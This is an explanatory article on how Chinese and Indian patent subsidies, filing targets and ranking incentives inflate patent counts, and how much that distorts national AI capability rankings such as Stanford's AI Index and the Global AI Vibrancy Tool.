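# How patent subsidies and targets distort the measurement of national AI capability

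## What a patent count measures and how AI rankings use it

Nobody can directly observe a country's AI capability, meaning its ability to invent, build and use AI systems, so analysts count patents, research papers and startups as indicators of it. When a government subsidizes patent filings, or sets filing targets for officials, universities and firms, the patent count can rise without any change in capability.

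The *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly compilation of AI statistics from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, includes two indicators that rank China and the United States in opposite order. China accounted for 74.2 percent of the world's AI patent grants in 2024 and the United States for 12.1 percent. But in 2025 American organizations released 50 notable AI models and Chinese ones 30, according to a list that the research group Epoch AI curates by hand. The two countries may be good at different things, or a patent from one may represent less invention than a patent from the other. Checking the second explanation requires knowing what goes into a patent count.

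### Applications, grants and families

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention for a limited time, usually 20 years. In exchange, the owner has to publish how the invention works. The patent office typically publishes a patent application about 18 months after it is filed, which is one reason patent statistics lag the research behind them. If an examiner finds the invention new and inventive enough, the office grants the patent. The patent then stays in force only as long as the owner pays renewal fees and nobody gets it annulled.

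An application count measures how many patents were sought, and a grant count measures how many were approved. A count of patents in force measures a stock, from which owners drop patents they decide are not worth the renewal fee. These counts can differ widely. The Star's *China dominates global patent race with record filings* (2025) put applications in China at 1.8 million in 2024 and grants at over 1 million. The US office received 603,194 applications that year and granted 319,815 patents, according to *Patents highlights*, a summary from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and trademarks. Dividing grants by applications does not give a success rate, because most grants are for applications filed in earlier years. China leads the United States by about three to one on both applications and grants.

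Two kinds of Chinese patent are easily confused. For an invention patent, examiners check that the invention is new and inventive. A utility model is cheaper, expires sooner, and does not go through that full examination. WIPO reports the two separately. A US "utility patent" is the counterpart of the Chinese invention patent, not of the utility model. A Chinese total that includes utility models is therefore not comparable with a US total of utility patents, which have all been examined.

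A patent applies only in the territory of the office that granted it, so a company needs several patents to protect an invention in several markets. The filings that cover one invention across countries make up a patent family. Analysts who want to count inventions usually count families, which avoids counting an invention again for each country. Counting families does not help much when an applicant splits one idea into three thin applications at home, because each can start its own family.

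An applicant can seek patent protection in over 150 countries by filing one application under the Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT), according to WIPO's *International Patent Applications Rose in 2025*. To get a patent in any of those countries, the applicant must then pay that country's office and satisfy its examiner. WIPO's *Patent Cooperation Treaty Yearly Review 2026* (2026) puts the number of PCT applications in 2025 at about 275,900, of which applicants filed 78,648 at China's office. That is 28.5 percent, while China's share of all patent applications is nearly half. The difference could mean that many Chinese inventions are not worth the cost of protecting abroad, or that their owners sell at home.

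### Counting by office or by applicant

*Global patent filings hit record high in 2025, China leads* (People's Daily Online, 2026) summarizes WIPO's latest worldwide totals, published in November 2026 in *World Intellectual Property Indicators 2026*. Applicants filed 3.9 million patent applications in 2025, up 6 percent from the year before, the fastest growth in nearly a decade. Applicants from China filed 1.9 million of these, those from the United States 489,766, from Japan 466,301, from South Korea 319,210 and from Germany 132,714. Applicants from India filed more than 100,000 for the first time.

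These figures count applications by the applicant's country, wherever in the world they were filed. Counts by patent office differ. The US office received 603,194 applications in 2024, many more than American applicants file worldwide, because foreign companies want protection in the American market. Japan's office received 306,855, far fewer than Japanese applicants filed at home and abroad. (The office figures are a year older than the applicant figures, but a year's growth cannot produce gaps of that size.) An office count therefore reflects how attractive a country's market is as well as how inventive its people are. A count by applicant's country avoids that problem, but it counts an invention once for every country where its owner files. China leads the United States by about three to one in the count by office and by nearly four to one in the count by applicant.

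A third method assigns patents to countries by where the inventors live. WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (July 2026) uses it to count published patent families in generative AI. There were 18,862 in 2024 and 37,808 in 2025, together more than in the previous ten years combined. Inventors in China account for over 43,000 of those 56,670 families, or about 76 percent. Countries' shares overlap a little because some families list inventors from more than one country. The US figure rose from about 1,185 in 2023 to over 4,380 in 2025, growing faster than China's but from a much smaller base.

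Only about 9 percent of the 2025 families had publications in two or more jurisdictions, compared with about 14 percent for 2023, calculated from WIPO's figures. Applicants often file at home first and abroad later, so the newest families always look more domestic than they will end up. WIPO gives this as one reason for the low share, along with Chinese applicants' habit of filing mostly in China. The fall may also be a sign of weaker inventions.

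### What has to hold for patents to stand for capability

To get from "more patents" to "more AI capability", an analyst has to assume that research yields inventions, that inventors everywhere patent about the same share of what they invent, and that one patent is worth about as much as another. (The analyst also has to be able to tell which patents concern AI, which is harder than it sounds.) A little arithmetic shows where things can go wrong:

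number of applications = inventions × share that inventors patent × applications per invention

Suppose two countries each produce 1,000 inventions. Inventors in one country apply to patent 30 percent of them and inventors in the other 60 percent, with one application per invention. The counts are then 300 and 600, so the second country looks twice as inventive even though both produced the same number of inventions.

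A subsidy for filing changes the two right-hand terms. When filing costs less, or earns money, people file on ideas they would not otherwise have thought worth the fee. If the subsidy is paid per application, they can also earn more by splitting one idea into several applications. The assumption of similar patenting rates then fails. The assumption of similar worth fails too, because the extra patents tend to be among the least valuable. A subsidy may also encourage some real research, in which case part of the growth in the count reflects that research.

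Companies patent at quite different rates even where no government interferes. By WIPO's count, OpenAI held 35 patent filings as of late 2025, and it released 19 notable models that year, the most of any organization in the AI Index. WIPO thinks the company relies mainly on trade secrets and speed. The largest holder of generative AI patents is SoftBank, a Japanese telecommunications and investment group with 2,985 families, which is not among the twenty organizations that the AI Index lists for notable models in 2025. SoftBank filed virtually all of these patents in 2023, and they were published in 2025. Japan's national total rose from 398 families in 2023 to 3,835 in 2025, but fewer than 900 of the 2025 families came from anyone other than SoftBank. One company's filing policy moved Japan past South Korea into third place, and a reader could not tell this from the national total.

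### Goodhart's law

Patent counts are already an imprecise measure of invention, and subsidies push them upward. Goodhart's law says that a measure becomes less reliable once somebody uses it as a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in the 1970s. A patent count carried information about invention because filing took time and money, so people mostly filed when they had something to protect. Once filing itself is rewarded, people also file for the reward, and the count tracks invention less closely. Gaming an indicator means raising it to earn a reward without raising what it should measure. This can be legal, as when a firm files real but trivial inventions to collect a payment.

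Averaging patent counts over many years reduces random error but does not remove the bias from gaming. The AI Index contains a small example of random error. Its text gives the United States 15,290 AI patent grants in 2024, while its chart gives 15,920. The chart's figure fits the 12.1 percent share, so the text probably swaps two digits. Such slips are as likely to raise a figure as to lower it, so they cancel out over enough figures. If each year's count is typically off by 10 percent in a random direction, a nine-year average is off by only about 3 percent, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. If payments instead inflate each year's count by 30 percent, the average is 30 percent too high regardless of how many years it covers.

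Combining many indicators in one ranking does not reliably remove the distortion either. Errors in the counts of patents, papers and startups would partly cancel if they were independent, but a government that wants to look strong in technology may well reward all three at once, which would inflate the counts together.

Some one-sided errors have causes other than gaming, and some make China's numbers too low. The AI Index tracks open-source AI projects on GitHub, an American platform, and notes that this misses Chinese developers who use domestic platforms such as Gitee, so China's share is probably too low. An analyst who corrects only the errors that inflate one country's numbers will introduce a new bias.

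### How the rankings are built

The AI Index itself reports each indicator separately and gives no overall score. Its count of granted AI patents, taken from a European Patent Office database, rose from 3,866 worldwide in 2010 to 131,121 in 2024. Its count of papers covers English-language publications in the open catalog OpenAlex, about 258,000 for 2024. China has 17.8 percent of these and the United States 7.3 percent, but 39.3 percent have no known country. Among papers with a known country, China's share would be about 29 percent.

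For an overall ranking Stanford has a companion product, the Global AI Vibrancy Tool. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, published the full recipe for that year's edition, which has 42 indicators in eight groups, or "pillars", for 36 countries. They treat patenting and journal publications as key signs of a country's capacity to innovate, which is the chain of assumptions above in a short form. Each indicator first goes onto a common scale:

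score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

The country with the most AI patents gets 100 and the one with the fewest gets 0. A weighted average of the indicators gives the pillar's score, and a weighted average of the pillars gives the total. Four senior members of the AI Index team each proposed weights from 0 to 10, and the median became the default, which users can change with sliders. Multiplying an indicator's share of its pillar by the pillar's share of the total gives its real influence:

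| Indicator (2024 edition) | Pillar | Share of pillar | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI patent grants | Research and development | 11.4% | 3.3% |
| AI journal and conference papers | Research and development | 20.0% | 5.7% |
| Citations to those papers | Research and development | 21.4% | 6.1% |
| Notable machine learning models | Research and development | 12.9% | 3.7% |
| Newly funded AI companies | Economy | 14.3% | 3.3% |
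| Private investment in AI | Economy | 15.9% | 3.6% |

Patents alone can therefore distort this ranking only slightly. A country that went from the fewest AI patents to the most, entirely by gaming, would gain 3.3 points out of 100. Because of the scaling, when the country with the most patents inflates its count, it lowers other countries' scores and leaves its own unchanged. With the AI Index's 2024 figures of about 98,000 grants for China, 15,920 for the United States and a lowest value close to zero, the formula gives China a patent score of 100 and the United States 16. If half of China's patents were worthless and were removed from the count, China would still score 100, but the US score would rise to about 32, adding half a point to its total.

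*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) extended the data through 2024 and trimmed the set of indicators, so the percentages in the table may not hold exactly for the newer edition. AI Spectrum India's *India ranks third in Global AI Vibrancy Index* lists talent among the index's pillars, though it was not a separate pillar before. Aigazine's *US tops 2025 AI rankings with 78.60 score as 36 countries compete* gives scores of 78.60 for the United States, 36.95 for China and 21.59 for India. The first two are more than 40 points apart, so no plausible correction to patents would change their order. A point or two could matter more further down the ranking, where scores may be closer.

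The gap is much smaller in the Global AI Innovation Index, which the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, a state institute, produces with Peking University. *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (刘, 2026), a news report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reports scores of 78.44 for the United States and 60.49 for China. The index covers 46 countries and has 41 indicators under five headings. The American lead shrank from 22.02 points for 2023 to 19.96 for 2024 and 17.95 for 2025. AI patent grants per head is one of the indicators on which the gap closed by more than 10 points. If all 41 indicators counted equally, a 10-point change on one of them would move the total by about a quarter of a point, or about an eighth of the amount by which the lead shrank between 2024 and 2025.

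Counting patents per head changes how inflation affects a country's score. According to the AI Index, South Korea had 14.3 AI patent grants per 100,000 people in 2024, Luxembourg 12.3 (from only about 80 patents), China 7.0 and the United States 4.7. On this measure, China is not at the top of the scale, so any inflation in its count raises its own score. Its lead over the United States would disappear if a third of its grants were padding, compared with five sixths on the raw totals.

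Other rankings use fewer of these counts or include them only indirectly. *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025) compares nine of them. The 2024 Government AI Readiness Index, from the consultancy Oxford Insights, uses no patents, but it includes AI research papers and the number of AI "unicorns", private startups valued above a billion dollars. It averages indicators within each dimension, then dimensions, then pillars, so papers and unicorns each make up about 2 percent of the total. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index includes patents through one of its 28 indicators, "frontier technology readiness", which comes from a United Nations agency and is based partly on counts of scientific publications and of patents on frontier technologies.

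## How subsidies, quotas and promotion rules pay people to file

Shanghai began paying local applicants' patent fees in 1999. China was about to join the World Trade Organization, officials worried that domestic firms could not compete with foreign ones, and the central government had issued guidelines urging the regions to promote high-tech industry. Other provinces copied the idea, and 29 of 30 had a program by 2007. *Behind the recent surge of Chinese patenting* (Li, 2012) argues that the programs played an important role in the growth of filings by making firms, universities, research institutes and individuals more inclined to patent.

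### Payments at each stage

The provinces paid for different things, which Dang and Motohashi (2013) identified in *Patent statistics* from official documents, news reports and telephone calls to local officials. In their typical case, filing for an invention patent cost 950 yuan in official fees and about 3,000 yuan for a patent attorney. The applicant then had three years to request an examination, for another 2,500 yuan, or let the application lapse. If the examiner approved the application, registration and the first renewal fee added about 1,450 yuan. The total was about 7,900 yuan.

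A filing subsidy refunded some or all of the filing fee soon after the application was filed. Fifteen of the 29 provinces covered the full fee at some point, and eleven covered part of it. An examination subsidy did the same for the examination fee. Applicants kept both payments even if the examiner later rejected the application. A grant reward went only to applicants who got a patent, and it ranged from 500 yuan in Hebei to 15,000 yuan in Tibet. The Tibet reward was nearly twice the total cost of getting a patent.

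Shanghai and Tibet refunded both fees in full and also paid a grant reward of at least 2,000 yuan, as did Fujian from 2006. Beijing refunded fees but paid no grant reward. Anhui, the only province that explicitly excluded foreign-controlled companies, paid only the grant reward. Shanghai revised its terms in 2012. According to Managing IP's *How patent subsidies boost R&D*, the city then repaid 80 percent of the application fees for an invention patent once the office had accepted the application, and all of the examination fee.

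### When an application is worth filing

The effect of these payments on a single applicant fits in one inequality. Let f be the filing subsidy, p the chance of a grant, V what the patent is worth to its owner, g the grant reward and c the cost of applying. Somebody who cares only about the expected return will file when

f + p(V + g) > c

As an illustration, suppose c = 8,000 yuan, close to the fees above, and p = 0.5. Without a subsidy, the patent must be worth more than 16,000 yuan to justify filing. Now add f = 3,000 yuan, a little less than the official filing and examination fees combined, and g = 10,000 yuan, within the range that provinces paid. The left side becomes 3,000 + 0.5V + 5,000, which exceeds 8,000 for any V above zero. The applicant therefore gains by filing for any patent with an even chance of approval, however little it is worth.

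Rearranging the inequality gives the lowest value at which filing pays:

V > (c − f) ÷ p − g

Applicants receive a filing subsidy whether or not the patent is granted, but they receive a grant reward only if it is. One yuan of filing subsidy therefore lowers the minimum value at which a patent is worth applying for by two yuan when the chance of a grant is 50%, and by ten yuan when it is 10%. One yuan of grant reward lowers that minimum by one yuan in both cases.

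| Support (illustrative, c = 8,000 yuan) | Lowest worthwhile V if p = 0.5 | Lowest worthwhile V if p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16,000 | 80,000 |
| Filing subsidy of 3,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Grant reward of 10,000 | 6,000 | 70,000 |
| Both | 0 | 40,000 |

The inequality treats the cost as a single payment, although applicants pay for registration only if the patent is granted. Counting the registration cost only when it is due lowers the unsubsidized threshold from 16,000 to about 14,550 yuan. The inequality also ignores the wait for a grant. In Dang and Motohashi's data, Chinese invention patents took almost four years on average from filing to grant, so an applicant would value a reward paid at grant at less than its face amount. Some local governments paid at filing because a distant and uncertain reward did little to get people to apply.

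### How applicants respond to each payment

Judging by the table, filing subsidies should draw in applications with little chance of approval. The incentive is even stronger for applicants who write the application without an attorney and don't plan to request an examination, because their only cost is the 950-yuan filing fee, which some provinces refunded in full. The application still enters the statistics. Dang and Motohashi found that applications were less likely to end in a patent where provinces subsidized the filing fee.

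The examination fee normally makes applicants reconsider. By the time it is due, they may have found an earlier invention that rules out a grant, or lost hope of selling the product, and many then drop the application. A subsidy for the fee removes most of the reason to drop it, so examiners receive applications that the applicants themselves no longer believe in. This raises the share of filings that end in a grant, because only examined applications can be granted. The quality of filings could therefore be falling even when the grant rate is steady or rising.

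Rewards for granted patents encourage applicants to claim less, though they give no reason to file something an examiner will reject. A patent's claims define what it covers, and each feature added to a claim narrows it. For example, a claim to a lamp that dims when the room is empty would cover many lamps, and an examiner may well find an older one that fits it. Adding a brass base and a sensor tilted at 30 degrees makes the claim more likely to succeed, but a competitor can then avoid it by using a steel base. An applicant who wants the reward more than the protection loses little by adding the brass base.

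Dang and Motohashi found narrower claims where applicants could receive rewards for granted patents. Applicants narrowed their claims to get patents granted more easily, and this was clearest among universities, research institutes and individuals, who often have no product to protect. Companies narrowed their claims less, presumably because a narrow patent would leave their products open to imitation. Zhejiang in 2006 and Hunan in 2007 replaced their fee subsidies with rewards for granted patents. This probably reduced the number of hopeless applications but did nothing to discourage worthless patents.

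Subsidies also reach people with good inventions. A small firm may have a patentable idea worth far more than 16,000 yuan but lack the cash for fees and an attorney. Some of the extra filings under a subsidy therefore represent real inventions that the count would otherwise miss.

### Tax breaks for high-tech firms

For a profitable company, official "high-tech" status is worth far more than fee refunds. Certification lowers the income tax rate from 25 to 15 percent, and to qualify, a company must own intellectual property behind its main products. According to Bloomberg's *China Claims More Patents Than Any Country*, certified firms have received these tax cuts since 2008, along with annual subsidies of 500,000 yuan in provinces such as Hainan.

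A company with 10 million yuan of taxable profit saves a million yuan a year through the lower rate. If it needs five more patents to qualify (again an illustrative figure), each is worth 200,000 yuan a year in tax alone, many times the highest provincial grant reward. Further patents do not increase the saving, so a company gains most from having just enough by the time officials check. The saving is also the same whether or not the patents protect anything.

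Some companies committed fraud. Bloomberg described firms that used patent filings to get tax breaks for themselves and residency benefits for their employees. The science ministry revoked the status of at least 14 companies in 2018 without giving specific reasons. A patent lawyer quoted in the article thought officials had little motive to vet applicants strictly.

Patents can also help a company win government contracts and regulatory advantages. The legal scholar Taorui Guan calls the whole arrangement a "coordinated patent regime", in which the state uses patents to steer both public and private resources. A patent mostly stops earning this kind of support once it has served its purpose. Bloomberg put the annual renewal fee for an invention patent at 900 yuan at first and up to 8,000 yuan later, which the owner had to pay without government help. An owner who filed for a reward has little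 reason to keep paying after collecting it.

### Official targets

*Year-End Rush and Career Tournament* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports that China's patent office set the first explicit national target for growth in patent filings in 2001, at 14 percent a year. Most provinces set their own targets in 2005 and 2006, and about 60 percent of them aimed for 10 to 15 percent a year. At 14 percent a year, filings double in a little over five years, whether or not research grows as fast.

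Prud'homme (2012), in *China's Government-Set Patent Targets and Performance Indicators*, found over 10 national patent targets and over 150 provincial ones in the policy documents of the time, most of them due in 2015. One national strategy called for 2 million applications a year by 2015. Hebei's target was 25,000 applications a year, and it set none for grants. Tianjin aimed for 200,000 applications over three years, but also for 40,000 patents in force, a third of them invention patents. Tianjin's second target is harder to meet with worthless filings, because applicants have to get the patents granted and keep paying to maintain them.

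A target can count applications whose fees were never paid, and it can count the same idea twice. Prud'homme notes that applicants receive an application number even if they never pay the fee, although the application soon becomes invalid. They can also file for both a utility model and an invention patent on the same idea, take the quicker utility model first, and give it up when the invention patent is granted. The plans he reviewed did not mention this possible double counting.

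Governments also used patents to judge people and institutions, so targets affected careers. Tianjin's 2011–2015 plan made intellectual property part of the evaluation of party and government leaders and the heads of state-owned firms. The agency that supervises China's large state firms gave them patent indicators, including the number of filings, that appeared to be binding. The government appoints the executives of such firms, who therefore have reason to prefer quick results to slow research. In 2009, 65 percent of the applications from large and medium-sized state firms were for utility models and designs, which are quicker to get than invention patents.

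Jiangsu's plan made patents a key element in evaluating research at universities and institutes. An institution under this rule has good reason to consider patents when it hires staff or awards titles. For academics, g in the inequality then includes a professorship as well as a cash payment. V may be close to zero, since a university rarely makes a product that a patent could protect.

Prud'homme wrote for the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China, which represents foreign companies, and his inventory records what governments asked for but doesn't measure how applicants responded. He also credits some provinces, such as Liaoning and Zhejiang, for including research spending and the commercial use of patents in their evaluations. The central government was also aware of the problem. Its patent strategy for 2011–2020 emphasized patents owned per million people over growth in applications,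 though it also contained the goal of 2 million filings. But IPKat's *China's patent targets for 2020* (2015) reported a plan to triple the number of patents filed by local inventors by 2020.

Chen and colleagues offer a practical reason why officials kept counting applications. Invention patents in their data took an average of 966 days to be granted, and a patent's quality takes even longer to become clear. A mayor may have left the post by then, but an application counts as soon as it is filed.

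### The year-end rush

Chinese patent targets are annual, and applicants file heavily just before the deadline. China IPR's *The End-of-Year Patenting Rush and Innovation in China* (2021) summarizes the argument that government targets led applicants "to game the system" and that patents filed near the end of the year received fewer forward citations than those filed in other months. The gap widened after 2000, when patents entered state planning. On this account, local governments that expect in the autumn to miss their targets push through whatever applications they can find.

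Chen and colleagues think competition among officials matters more than the targets. Each level of the Chinese administration appoints the leaders of the level below, so provincial leaders decide which of their city officials to promote, largely by comparing them with one another. Cities can follow each other's filings during the year. In Chen and colleagues' model, a city that files a lot early alerts its rivals, which then try harder to catch up. Filings in the last weeks of the year are the most effective because rivals have no time to respond. The model predicts a year-end rush in every city, and a bigger one in cities that have fallen behind.

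To test this, they used 26 million applications from 358 cities between 1985 and 2019. In the average city, November and December accounted for 21.8 percent of a year's filings, compared with 16.7 percent if filings were spread evenly. They then ranked the cities in each province by how fast their filings had grown through September and divided them into fifths. The share filed in the last two months was about 4.7 percentage points higher in the slowest fifth than in the fastest.

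The rush is hard to explain by targets alone. It existed before 2001, when there was no national growth target, and it persisted in cities whose filings had grown by more than 20 percent by September, well above what most provinces asked for. Among those cities, too, the lower-ranked ones rushed more. Targets still seem to have made the rush worse, since the difference between leading and trailing cities grew after 2005. If Chen and colleagues are right, abolishing a target will not end the rush as long as superiors keep comparing cities by their filings.

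A December peak alone does not prove gaming. South Korea has one without any national growth target, and organizations everywhere hurry to finish things by year-end. A peak would also be harmless if applicants were only bringing forward filings planned for January. Chen and colleagues found no sign of this, since a city's rank in September did not predict its share of filings early the following year. Together with the lower citations, this suggests that many of the year-end applications would not otherwise have been filed.

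### Patent agencies

Chen and colleagues suggest that city officials use patent agencies, which draft and submit applications for a fee, to get inventors to file. In their account, a local official invites an inventor for "a cup of tea", encourages them to file on an idea that is half-finished or not very good, and has the local government cover most of the cost. The attorney's fee, about 3,000 yuan per application, was the largest item in Dang and Motohashi's cost estimate. Agencies therefore earn more when they file more, and have no obvious reason to talk a client out of filing. One of Chen's co-authors received an advertisement from an agency offering a bulk discount for help with "the year-end rush".

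The data fit this explanation. Agencies handle their largest share of filings in December, and the share is higher in cities with a bigger year-end rush. From January to October, patents filed through agencies are about as good, judged by citations, as those inventors file themselves, but in November and December they are clearly worse. If agencies attracted weaker inventors, the difference should appear all year. However, the data do not show who approached whom, and an inventor in a hurry might turn to an agency without any official's encouragement.

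### India's university rankings

In India, a university ranking provides much of the incentive to file that promotions provide in China. Indian patent applications rose 37.5 percent to 105,163 in 2025, People's Daily Online reported from WIPO's figures. Filings at India's patent office, which also include those from foreign applicants, had already grown from 58,503 in fiscal year 2020–21 to 110,375 in 2024–25, according to 360info.

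Universities account for much of this. AcademicJobs, a recruitment site, reports 37,681 filings by educational institutions in 2024–25, up 62 percent in a year, which would be 34 percent of the year's total. Chettri (2024), in *4 private universities ahead of all IITs together in patent applications*, found that Lovely Professional University, a private university, filed 1,387 applications in 2022–23, compared with 803 from all the Indian Institutes of Technology, the country's leading engineering schools, combined.

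The government cut filing fees for these institutions by 80 percent in 2021, which left an initial fee of 1,600 rupees, or less than 20 US dollars. AcademicJobs also mentions reimbursements of up to 200,000 rupees per filing and payments to faculty of 5,000 to 15,000 rupees per patent, but it is a recruitment site and a weak source for such figures.

The reward comes from the National Institutional Ranking Framework, the government's official ranking of universities. *The Illusion of Innovation* (Srivastava, 2026) explains that one of the ranking's formulas awards up to 5 marks for the number of patents "published" in the previous three years. An application is normally published before anyone decides whether it deserves a patent. The marks therefore do not depend on p, and they belong with the filing subsidy f in the inequality. By the weights AcademicJobs gives, published applications are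 worth at most 1.5 points out of 100 in the overall ranking, and granted patents about 3. That is a small part of the score, but few other ways of raising it can be as cheap. The Probe points out that a university can also advertise the number of its applications to students and accreditation bodies.

Srivastava's example is Galgotias University, which ranked third among Indian academic applicants in 2023. In February 2026 it had to withdraw from the India AI Impact Summit after displaying a Chinese-made robot dog. The episode reveals little about the university's patents, but it led to a question in parliament about why universities file so many, the news site ThePrint reported. There are also signs of weak filings in AI more generally. An industry report quoted by Nasscom Community found that academic institutions among the 15 largest filers of AI patents in India had obtained grants for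 only 1.1 percent of their applications. Some of the other applications were probably too recent to have been decided, so the final share should be higher.

India's patent office granted 103,057 patents in 2023–24, when it was clearing a backlog, and only 33,504 the year after. An analyst who used grants to measure invention would wrongly conclude that Indian invention had fallen by two thirds.

It is not known how much of the increase in filings is due to the fee cut and the ranking. The India Forum's *India's IP Surge* (2026) attributes the surge to a few private universities responding to distorted incentives, and the timing and concentration of filings support that view. But ThePrint also mentions faster processing and outreach to more than 2.5 million students and faculty, which could have produced some real applications. India changed its fees nationwide at once, so the effect is much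 harder to isolate than in China, where researchers could compare provinces that started their programs in different years and paid for different things.

In November 2026 NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy institute, launched a public scoreboard that ranks states by patent applications and research papers, with Tamil Nadu first on both, according to Rediff's *India's S&T Scoreboard* (2026). Its stated purpose is to help states see where they stand and make better policy. Chinese city officials compete over such numbers because their superiors use them to decide promotions. Indian state governments answer to voters, who are less likely to care how many patents their state has filed, so they may feel less pressure to inflate the count.

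## How much of the growth in filings the incentives caused

Guangdong, Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang filed 59 percent of China's domestic applications for invention patents between 1998 and 2008, according to Dang and Motohashi. Lin, Wu and Wu report in *Could government lead the way* (2021) that all but Zhejiang were among the first six places to subsidize patenting. This overlap does not show that the subsidies caused the filings, because these are mostly rich regions with many engineers, which would have filed a lot anyway and could afford to start subsidizing early.

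One or two companies can mislead an analyst. The telecommunications equipment makers Huawei and ZTE are both in Guangdong, which introduced its subsidies in 2000. In the following years, both firms obtained patents that became essential to mobile phone standards. An analyst who simply compared provinces would credit Guangdong's subsidies with those excellent patents. Dang and Motohashi therefore left the 12 largest applicants out of their tests of patent quality, which removed more than half of the applications in that dataset.

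### Comparing provinces that started at different times

Most studies avoid the problem by comparing changes in filings instead of levels, so that a province's higher starting level doesn't affect the estimate. Suppose province A starts paying subsidies and its filings rise from 100 to 180 over three years, while filings in province B, which has no subsidy yet, rise from 50 to 70. A's filings have grown by 80 percent and B's by 40 percent. Dividing 1.8 by 1.4 gives 1.29, so the subsidy appears to have raised A's filings by 29 percent.

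The calculation assumes that A would have grown at B's rate without the subsidy. Lin and colleagues checked this assumption by comparing filing trends from 1995 to 1998, before any province had a program. The trend in the six provinces that started earliest did not differ significantly from the trend elsewhere, even when they added later starters to the early group. They also found no clear link between when a province started and its income or patents per person.

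That is reassuring, but the test uses only 84 observations and could easily miss a moderate difference in trends. It also cannot rule out that provinces encouraged patenting in other ways at the same time, such as by including patents in officials' evaluations. Nearly every province had a program by 2007, leaving few without one to compare against after that, so the comparisons between provinces get most of their information from the years around 1999 to 2007.

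### The 30 percent estimate

Dang and Motohashi matched patent records to a government survey of large and medium-sized industrial firms. Their main equation, simplified, is

log(patents) = a × log(research spending in the previous year) + b × subsidies + other factors

The other factors include the number of employees and the industry. The coefficient a measures how strongly patents are related to research spending, and b measures how much a firm's patents rise when its province subsidizes them, with research spending held constant. One version of the equation compares each firm only with itself in other years, so permanent differences between firms cannot affect the result.

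Dang and Motohashi removed unreliable entries, which left 9,969 firms with usable figures for research spending in 1998–2007. Only 1,419 of these filed at least one invention patent from 1999 to 2008. They then took the 86 firms with research figures for every year and used the equation to predict those firms' patents with and without subsidies. In a draft of the paper, they estimated that subsidies raised a typical firm's applications in 2008 by 23 percent and its granted patents by 26 percent. In the 2015 published version, both estimates are above 30 percent.

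Patent counts still carried information. Firms that spent more on research filed more patents, even after allowing for firm size, and firms with more patents earned a higher return on their assets. The link between patents and returns mostly disappeared when Dang and Motohashi compared each firm with itself over time, so counts seem better at distinguishing inventive firms from uninventive ones than at tracking a single firm's progress.

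Later versions of Dang and Motohashi's paper found that subsidies increased grants as much as applications. This surprised them, since examiners should reject many of the weak filings that subsidies attract. They attribute it to the narrow claims that grant rewards encourage. Their 2013 working paper had instead concluded that subsidies did not affect the trend in grants, particularly for businesses, and that the growth in grants reflected better technology. If that were right, an analyst could avoid the inflation by counting grants instead of applications.

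The estimate rose from zero to 26 percent and then to more than 30 percent in successive versions, so it depends a good deal on choices about data and method. The later versions are better evidence than the first because they hold research spending constant, but the difference between 26 and 30 percent probably means little.

### A 30 percent increase in the count is a small part of the growth

The 30 percent is easy to misread as the share of China's patent growth that subsidies caused. It is the amount by which subsidies raised the count in a given year. Domestic applications grew by about 30 percent *a year* from 1999 to 2009, by Dang and Motohashi's figures, which multiplies the count by 13.8. (That the two numbers are both 30 is a coincidence.) If subsidies raised the final year's count by a share s, then without them the count would have grown by a factor of

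13.8 ÷ (1 + s)

The table shows this calculation for both of Dang and Motohashi's estimates and a much higher one from Li's 2012 study. According to Dang and Motohashi, Li found that patent promotion policies raised firms' propensity to patent by as much as 160 percent.

| Subsidies raised the 2009 count by | Growth without subsidies, 1999–2009 | Yearly growth without subsidies | Share of the added filings due to subsidies |
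|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (growth as observed) | 13.8-fold | 30% | 0% |
| 23% (Dang and Motohashi, draft) | 11.2-fold | 27% | 20% |
| 30% (Dang and Motohashi, published) | 10.6-fold | 27% | 25% |
| 160% (Li, upper figure) | 5.3-fold | 18% | 66% |

Without subsidies, filings would still have grown more than tenfold using the published estimate, and fivefold even using Li's figure. This calculation is rough because it applies results for industrial firms to all applicants, including universities and individuals, and treats 1999 as free of subsidies, although Shanghai began offering them that year. But subsidies would need to have had a far larger effect than either study found to account for most of the growth rate.

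Li's estimate may be too high for invention patents because it uses the application counts that firms reported in the survey. Dang and Motohashi checked these counts against the patent office's records and found that some firms had entered all the patents they owned instead of the year's applications, and that some had counted utility models or designs as invention patents. Where subsidies also encouraged utility models, as they often did, the second mistake would make the effect on invention patents look larger than it was.

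Research spending explains part of the remaining growth, but perhaps not most of it. Hu and Jefferson, in a 2009 study that Dang and Motohashi discuss, found that firms' patenting responded too weakly to research spending for spending to be the main cause. They pointed to foreign investment, changes in patent law and the decline of state-owned firms that rarely patented. An analyst therefore can't assume that all the growth not caused by subsidies came from more invention. When a firm starts patenting because its foreign competitors do, the count rises even if it invents nothing new.

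### A model of firms that choose between good and easy patents

*Haste Makes Waste* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) attributes a larger share of the growth to subsidies, though over a later period. It reports that applications per researcher had grown much faster in China than in the United States since the mid-2000s. By 2018, the average Chinese researcher produced almost twice as many applications as the average American researcher. Patent offices in the two countries approved similar shares of applications, so hopeless filings don't fully explain the gap.

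Their explanation uses a mathematical model of the economy in which firms can pursue radical inventions, which raise productivity a lot, or incremental ones, which add a little to existing inventions. Radical inventions require more skilled workers, and each firm's managers have limited time to divide between the two. The government cannot tell the two kinds apart, so it pays the same for either. Firms then shift toward incremental patents because these are cheaper to produce. As all firms expand their research at once, skilled workers become more expensive, which makes radical inventions even less attractive. Incremental patents also lose value as they accumulate, because each one leaves less to improve in the underlying invention.

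Cao and colleagues chose their model's parameters to match Chinese industrial firms in 2011–2013. In the model, subsidies that reward quantity account for 42 percent of the increase in patents from before 2008 to after, and for 73 percent of the fall in patent quality. The subsidies also lower yearly productivity growth by a third of a percentage point, even though firms produce more patents.

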